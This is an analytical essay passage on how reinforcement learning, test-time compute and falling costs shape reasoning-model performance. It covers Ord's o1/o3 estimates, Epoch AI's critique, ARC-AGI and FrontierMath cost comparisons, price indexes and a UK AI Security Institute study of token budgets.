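Ord used OpenAI's charts to estimate how the tenfold increase in reinforcement learning from o1 to o3 compares with letting a model think for longer. The test-time panel of o1's launch chart gives his slope of 30 points per tenfold increase in compute. In the training panel, he reads a rise in AIME accuracy from about 33% to 66% over a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning, which is about half that slope, so:

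gain from more thinking = 30 × log₁₀(T)

gain from more training = 15 × log₁₀(R)

Increasing test-time compute by a factor of T gives the same gain as increasing training compute by a factor of R when R = T². By this rule, it takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match a hundredfold increase in test-time compute, and 10 times as much to match a roughly threefold increase.

Ord checked the rule against a chart from o3's launch video, which uses another version of the AIME. The chart covers a thousandfold increase in training compute for o1 and a further tenfold increase for o3. Accuracy rises from about 26% to 88%, an average of 15.5 points per tenfold increase. His estimate that moving from o1 to o3 is worth as much as tripling o1's tokens also fits the rule. He found another threefold difference between o3 and GPT-5, but that is a weaker check because he had to assume that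 GPT-5 received ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3.

Reinforcement learning that yields little improvement for the compute it uses can still be worthwhile while it is a small part of training. Ord assumes that it took 1% as much compute as pre-training for o1 and 10% as much for o3. The tenfold increase would then have raised total training compute by about 9%, while getting the same improvement from longer thinking would have tripled the compute used for every answer. But once reinforcement learning takes as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase makes total training compute 5.5 times as high. Ord thinks xAI had reached that point with Grok 4 in July 2025.

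He goes on to estimate that a gain as large as the one between successive GPT generations, each trained with about 100 times more compute than the last, would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. The steps are:

1. A hundredfold increase in pre-training is worth about as much as a thousandfold increase in test-time compute, according to two earlier estimates.
2. A thousandfold increase in test-time compute is worth a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning, because 1,000² is 1,000,000.

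In its February 2026 reply, Epoch AI agrees that when a model can already solve a task with enough thinking, adding test-time compute often seems more efficient than adding reinforcement learning. But it considers Ord's data too thin for strong conclusions, because the charts have few points and OpenAI removed the numbers from the axes of o1's launch chart. Scaling trends also often depend on details that outsiders can't see.

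The exact multiple is very sensitive to the slope. Ord's endpoints for the training panel, 33% and 66%, give a slope of 16.5 points instead of 15. At that slope, matching a hundredfold increase in test-time compute takes about 4,300 times as much reinforcement learning, less than half of his headline figure. A slope of 20 points would lower the multiple to 1,000, and a slope of 30 points would lower it to 100.

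Epoch AI also argues that better algorithms can change the slope. It cites a study in which one reinforcement learning method had more than twice the slope, on comparable benchmarks, of GRPO, the method DeepSeek used to train R1. The result shows that the slope isn't fixed, but it may not apply to o1 and o3, because the experiments used much less compute than OpenAI's training. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the training cost, and Epoch expects that the methods have improved considerably since then.

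Epoch AI also notes that reinforcement learning can let a model do tasks that it couldn't do before with any amount of test-time compute. Ord argues that this is largely because the model learns to make good use of longer outputs. On those tasks, no value of T makes the two gains equal, so Ord's rule is most useful for benchmarks like the AIME, where both kinds of compute raise the score over the same range.

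### Longer chains and a newer base model

Some of the gain in the training panel may come from longer chains of thought rather than better reasoning, since reinforcement learning can produce both. R1-Zero's responses grew longer throughout its training, and OpenAI hasn't said whether it held o1's length constant. If each tenfold increase in training also doubled the length of the chains, then at 30 points per tenfold increase in test-time compute, the doubling would account for 9 of the 15 points. Only 6 would be left for better use of each token, and the return on training at equal test-time compute would be even lower than Ord estimates.

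The same problem affects o3's headline scores, since OpenAI says it increased the amount of reasoning tenfold along with the training. Ord's threefold estimate avoids it by comparing the models by the number of tokens they use.

However, it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. OpenAI may have built o3 on a newer base model, and any improvement from better pre-training would be part of the threefold advantage. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* says that the version of o3 OpenAI tested on the IOI problems had "additional fresher training data" compared with the version it tested on Codeforces. This is only weak evidence of a change in pre-training, because the paper doesn't say whether the new data was added then or at a later stage.

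If a better base model accounted for a factor of 1.5, the tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would have the same effect as doubling the number of tokens, rather than tripling it. At that rate, 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning would match a 16-fold increase in test-time compute instead of a hundredfold one.

If o3 used a larger base model than o1, its advantage in compute would also be smaller. If each o3 token took twice as much computation as an o1 token, o1 would need only 1.5 times as much compute to match o3, even though it needed three times as many tokens. o3's price is weak evidence against a much larger model, since o3 launched at a third less per token than o1 and OpenAI cut the price by another 80% two months later.

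## Do later models reach the same scores with less compute?

Later models have reached several of the early reasoning models' most expensive scores at a small fraction of the cost, but better training isn't the only reason. OpenAI's June 2025 price cut, for example, made o3 cheaper without changing the model. A newer model can also reach an old score at lower cost by using fewer tokens or doing less computation per token. In either case, better training has replaced some of the test-time compute that the score first required.

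### FrontierMath with an eighth of the tokens

Epoch AI compared two OpenAI models that both scored roughly 27% on FrontierMath. o4-mini, released in April 2025, used about 43 million output tokens at high reasoning effort, while GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, used about 5 million at low effort.

GPT-5.2 used 8.6 times fewer tokens than o4-mini, but Epoch AI estimates that the cost fell only about threefold, so each GPT-5.2 token must have cost nearly three times as much. GPT-5.2 used about a third of o4-mini's compute if the higher price reflects a larger model, or less than an eighth if both models use the same compute per token. A third is probably closer, because o4-mini was the small model in its generation.

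The 27% also seems high compared with the 10% that Epoch AI measured for the full o3 in April 2025. The token limit may explain the difference. If the 43 million tokens cover the same 290 problems, o4-mini averaged about 148,000 tokens per problem, more than the April limit of roughly 100,000. Epoch AI therefore probably retested o4-mini after raising the limit.

### ARC-AGI-1 from $4,560 to $0.52

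Cost fell much more on ARC-AGI-1. o3-preview scored 87.5% with 1,024 samples per task, at an estimated $4,560 per task. In 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% for $0.52 per task, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. ARC Prize lists a similar score, 97.5%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July 2026.

| Model | Date | Score | Cost per task | How many times cheaper than the 1,024-sample run |
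|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, 1,024 samples | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 | 1 |
| o3-preview, 6 samples | December 2024 | 75.7% | $26 | 175 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 90.5% | $11.64 | 390 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 98% | $0.52 | 8,800 |

The 8,800-fold ratio uses o3-pro's price for o3-preview. It would be about 6,500 at o1's price and 65,000 at o1-pro's.

The starting point also makes the fall in cost look larger. METR (2026), a research organization that tests AI models, describes measuring cost-efficiency by the least a model must spend to reach a target score. ARC Prize tested o3-preview with only two sample counts, so $4,560 is an upper limit on the cost of reaching 87.5%. The 6-sample run scored 12 points lower at a small fraction of that cost. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 22 points higher than the 6-sample run and cost one-fiftieth as much.

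Cheaper tokens can't explain the whole fall in cost. o3-preview used about 57 million tokens per task in the larger run. Even at $1 per million, $0.52 would buy only 520,000 tokens, or about 1% as many. At the $8 per million that OpenAI charged for the released o3 after its price cut, $0.52 would buy 65,000 tokens, slightly more than o3-preview used in one of its 1,024 chains. Unless each Gemini token takes vastly more computation, the newer model reached a higher score with far less compute.

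Part of that improvement may be specific to ARC puzzles, because later developers had more time to collect or generate similar ones for training. The two models' providers may also charge different margins. The result strongly suggests that these puzzles no longer require thousands of dollars of compute, but it doesn't show that the cost of reasoning in general has fallen 8,800-fold.

### Turning expensive answers into training data

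One way to make a score cheaper is to train a new model on the successful chains of thought from an expensive run. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in 2% of attempts. The developer could:

1. Sample 200 chains for each problem, of which about four will be correct.
2. Use a verifier to find the correct chains and discard the rest.
3. Train the next model to imitate the chains that remain.

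If the new model solves such problems in 60% of attempts, a single attempt does as well as about 45 attempts by the old model with a perfect verifier. Training has built a gain that first came from test-time compute into the model's weights, so the developer generates the 200 samples once, during training, rather than for every question.

A verifier that checks only final answers will keep some chains with bad reasoning. If the old model never solves a problem, there is no correct chain for any verifier to keep.

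In distillation, the new model is usually smaller than the one that generated the chains of thought, so each token also takes less compute to generate. DeepSeek, for example, fine-tuned a smaller Qwen model on R1's output. OpenAI has published too little about its training to show how much o3 or later models learned from o1's chains.

Developers can also train models to reason more briefly. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.

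Other savings come from how providers run a model. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all at once. This lowers cost and waiting time, but total arithmetic can rise because the large model rejects some of the drafts. New chips also make each operation cheaper without reducing the number of operations. A fall in dollars per question can therefore include savings that don't come from a better model.

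Epoch AI cautions that heavily distilled models tend to be more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. A small model that matches an older one's benchmark score may therefore be less capable on other tasks.

### Cheaper scores and more expensive records

For a wider view than one pair of models can give, Gundlach and colleagues combined Epoch AI's records of scores and token use with token prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied tokens by price to get the cost of running a whole benchmark, so a model with cheap tokens and very long chains doesn't look cheap. They then fitted this equation:

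log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × log-odds of the score + β₂ × time

The coefficient β₂ is the rate at which cost changes at a fixed score. The estimated fall of fivefold to tenfold a year is for models that offered the best combinations of score and cost. Across all models, cost fell only about half as fast. On GPQA Diamond, the fall ranged from 1.7-fold a year in the lowest band of scores to 31-fold in the highest.

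To isolate technical progress, the researchers looked at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so competition should keep prices close to the cost of running them, and a fall in price is less likely to come from shrinking profit margins. The researchers then divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left a reduction of about threefold a year.

They call this algorithmic progress, which includes better reasoning but also distillation, better training data, designs that use only part of the network for each token, and any software that runs a model more efficiently. The threefold figure therefore doesn't measure the yearly improvement in what a model does with a fixed amount of compute.

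Over the same period, the cost of running frontier models on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Both trends can hold because the newest models use larger networks and longer reasoning chains to reach scores that earlier models couldn't. A cheaper model matches those scores a year or so later, but by then newer frontier models have set higher ones.

Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much of the rise in scores was associated with higher spending, by measuring improvement over time with and without holding cost fixed. On GPQA Diamond, scores rose about half as fast when cost was fixed. On the mock AIME and SWE-bench Verified, higher spending explained much less of the rise.

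This can be consistent with Ord's estimate that longer output produced 92% of Claude's gain on the mock AIME and 63% of its gain on GPQA Diamond, because Ord held tokens fixed while Gundlach and colleagues held dollars fixed. If tokens become ten times cheaper, a model can write chains ten times as long for the same money. Ord would attribute the resulting gain to longer output, while Gundlach and colleagues would count it as progress at constant cost.

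Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning improved scores on the mock AIME and SWE-bench Verified without directly raising inference costs. This is doubtful in general, because such training often makes chains of thought much longer. Their comparison also covers many different models, so it shows that scores and spending rose together, but not what the scores would have been if developers had spent less.

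### Do all price indexes show such a fast fall?

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2026 Epoch AI report that estimates the cost of completing tasks has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023.

Zhu's own index combines 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale based on 4,605 benchmark scores. It measures a fall in the price per token at constant capability of about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026 (95% interval 10% to 59%). That is a factor of about 1.7 a year, compared with 5 to 10 in the estimate by Gundlach and colleagues.

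Much of the difference comes from what each study measures. Zhu estimates prices across the whole market, while Gundlach and colleagues follow the models with the best combinations of score and cost. A price per token also leaves out any saving from shorter chains. When Zhu followed only the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, the price fell by 37% a year for one level and 57% for a higher one. Both rates are still much slower than fivefold, but Zhu's period includes the first seven months of 2026, when the main index did not fall.

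Existing models' prices barely changed, and nearly all of the fall in price came in steps when new models entered the market. The three largest steps followed the arrival of DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, then the small versions of GPT-4.1, and then the small versions of GPT-5. This fits the idea that developers lower the cost of a given ability by putting it into smaller models, though Zhu didn't study how these models were trained.

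The price per completed task would be the most relevant index for test-time compute because it accounts for token use. Zhu reported a result for this index in the first version but withdrew it in a revision, where all twelve intervals include zero change. The token counts come from a single measurement in July or August 2026, which Zhu applied to all earlier months. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, so they neither confirm nor contradict the thirteenfold estimate.

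Test questions in the training data could also distort such figures. In Zhu's work, six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones showed signs consistent with this problem. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of the models, but in one version of the calculation it cut the yearly price fall from 53% to 30%. If newer models score well partly because they have seen the questions, the same score represents less ability each year, and the price of a given level of ability appears to fall faster than it does.

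### Three generations with the same large budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, compares models at the same token budgets rather than by price. It tests Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, all released between May 2025 and March 2026.

The five main benchmarks were:

- TerminalBench, which consists of tasks on a computer's command line
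- SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering problems
- FrontierMath, with only 12 problems in this study
- Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many fields
- HealthBench, in which a model responds to medical conversations and a grader applies criteria written by physicians

Each model had a budget of 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt, depending on the benchmark. The budget covered everything the model read and wrote, so it was much larger than the length of the reasoning. When the text grew too long, the model replaced older parts with a summary. It could submit up to 999 answers, but a separate model ended the attempt if several answers in a row were essentially the same.

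The researchers ran every task five times with feedback and five times without. The feedback showed whether each answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it earned. Without feedback, the model received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. In both cases, a task counted as solved if any submission was correct, and the HealthBench score was the best of any submission. The results are therefore closer to pass@k than to the accuracy a user would get from a final answer.

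The study also used earlier results for ten models, from o3 to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, on 71 cybersecurity challenges. In each challenge, a model has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The models could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt.

The table shows the average gain from raising the usual budget to the study's maximum, followed by two estimated changes from the oldest model to the newest. The third column counts a task as solved only if the model solved it in at least two runs. The last column uses only tasks that every model could solve.

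| Benchmark | Gain from the larger budget | Increase in share of tasks solved, oldest to newest | Fewer output tokens per solved task, oldest to newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 11.7 points (1 million to 10 million tokens) | 63 points | too few shared tasks |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.9 points (64,000 to 5 million) | 19 points | no clear change |
| TerminalBench | 1.3 points (7.3 million to 10 million) | 25 points | 39% |
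| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.3 points (16 million to 30 million) | 4 points | 22% |
| HealthBench | 0.3 points (16,000 to 10 million) | 10 points | 37% |
| Cybersecurity challenges | not reported | 49 points | 60% |

Newer models solved the same tasks with fewer tokens on four of the six benchmarks. But the savings over roughly a year were modest, from 22% to 60%, compared with the 88% that Epoch AI found on FrontierMath in eight months. Epoch AI compared a small model at high effort with a newer model at low effort, matching them on overall score, whereas McFadyen and colleagues ran every model at high effort and counted tokens only on tasks that a model had solved. A newer model can reach an old overall score with less compute by solving more tasks, even if it saves little on each one.

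Most of the improvement came from solving new tasks and solving tasks more consistently. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, the newest model's success rate on the tasks it could solve was an estimated 22 points higher than the oldest model's, and the newest model did not clearly use fewer tokens.

### Why a small budget can hide an improvement

McFadyen and colleagues also measured how many points each of six models gained from a tenfold increase in tokens once it had begun to solve tasks. They compared the models in all 15 possible pairs. On FrontierMath and TerminalBench, the newer model gained more in 12 of the 15 pairs. The pattern was even stronger on the cybersecurity challenges. On the other three benchmarks, there was little or no relationship between release date and gain.

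If release dates had no effect, at least 12 of 15 pairs would still favor the newer model about 7% of the time, so the result for any one benchmark is weak evidence. The FrontierMath curves are consistent with this result, since the two oldest models leveled off early while later ones generally kept improving. But the curves cover only 12 problems, and some of the newer models may have been trained on them.

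When the newer model gains more from extra tokens, its lead grows with the token budget. Suppose an older model scores 10% with 100,000 tokens and a newer one scores 15%, and each tenfold increase in tokens adds 5 points to the older model's score and 20 to the newer one's. The newer model then leads by 5 points at 100,000 tokens and by 20 points at 1 million.

| Tokens per task | Older model | Newer model | Lead |
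|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10% | 15% | 5 points |
| 1 million | 15% | 35% | 20 points |
| 10 million | 20% | 55% | 35 points |

All three rows are compute-matched if the models use the same compute per token. But a test that stopped at 100,000 tokens would miss most of the improvement, because the newer model's main advantage is that it can make good use of a long attempt. A test that limited o1 to the few hundred tokens GPT-4o uses would have the same problem.

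A larger budget doesn't always raise scores. On HealthBench, all six models' scores leveled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. The small models that Zavidnyi and colleagues trained with a tight length limit were ahead at small budgets and behind at large ones. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting scores over a wide range of budgets.

The newer models also needed parallel samples less. The researchers compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones with the same total token budget, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. At the maximum budget, splitting the tokens raised the average score by 19 points on Humanity's Last Exam but by only 3 on FrontierMath. The benefit tended to shrink with newer models on all five main benchmarks, and on FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, even though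 this scoring favors multiple attempts.
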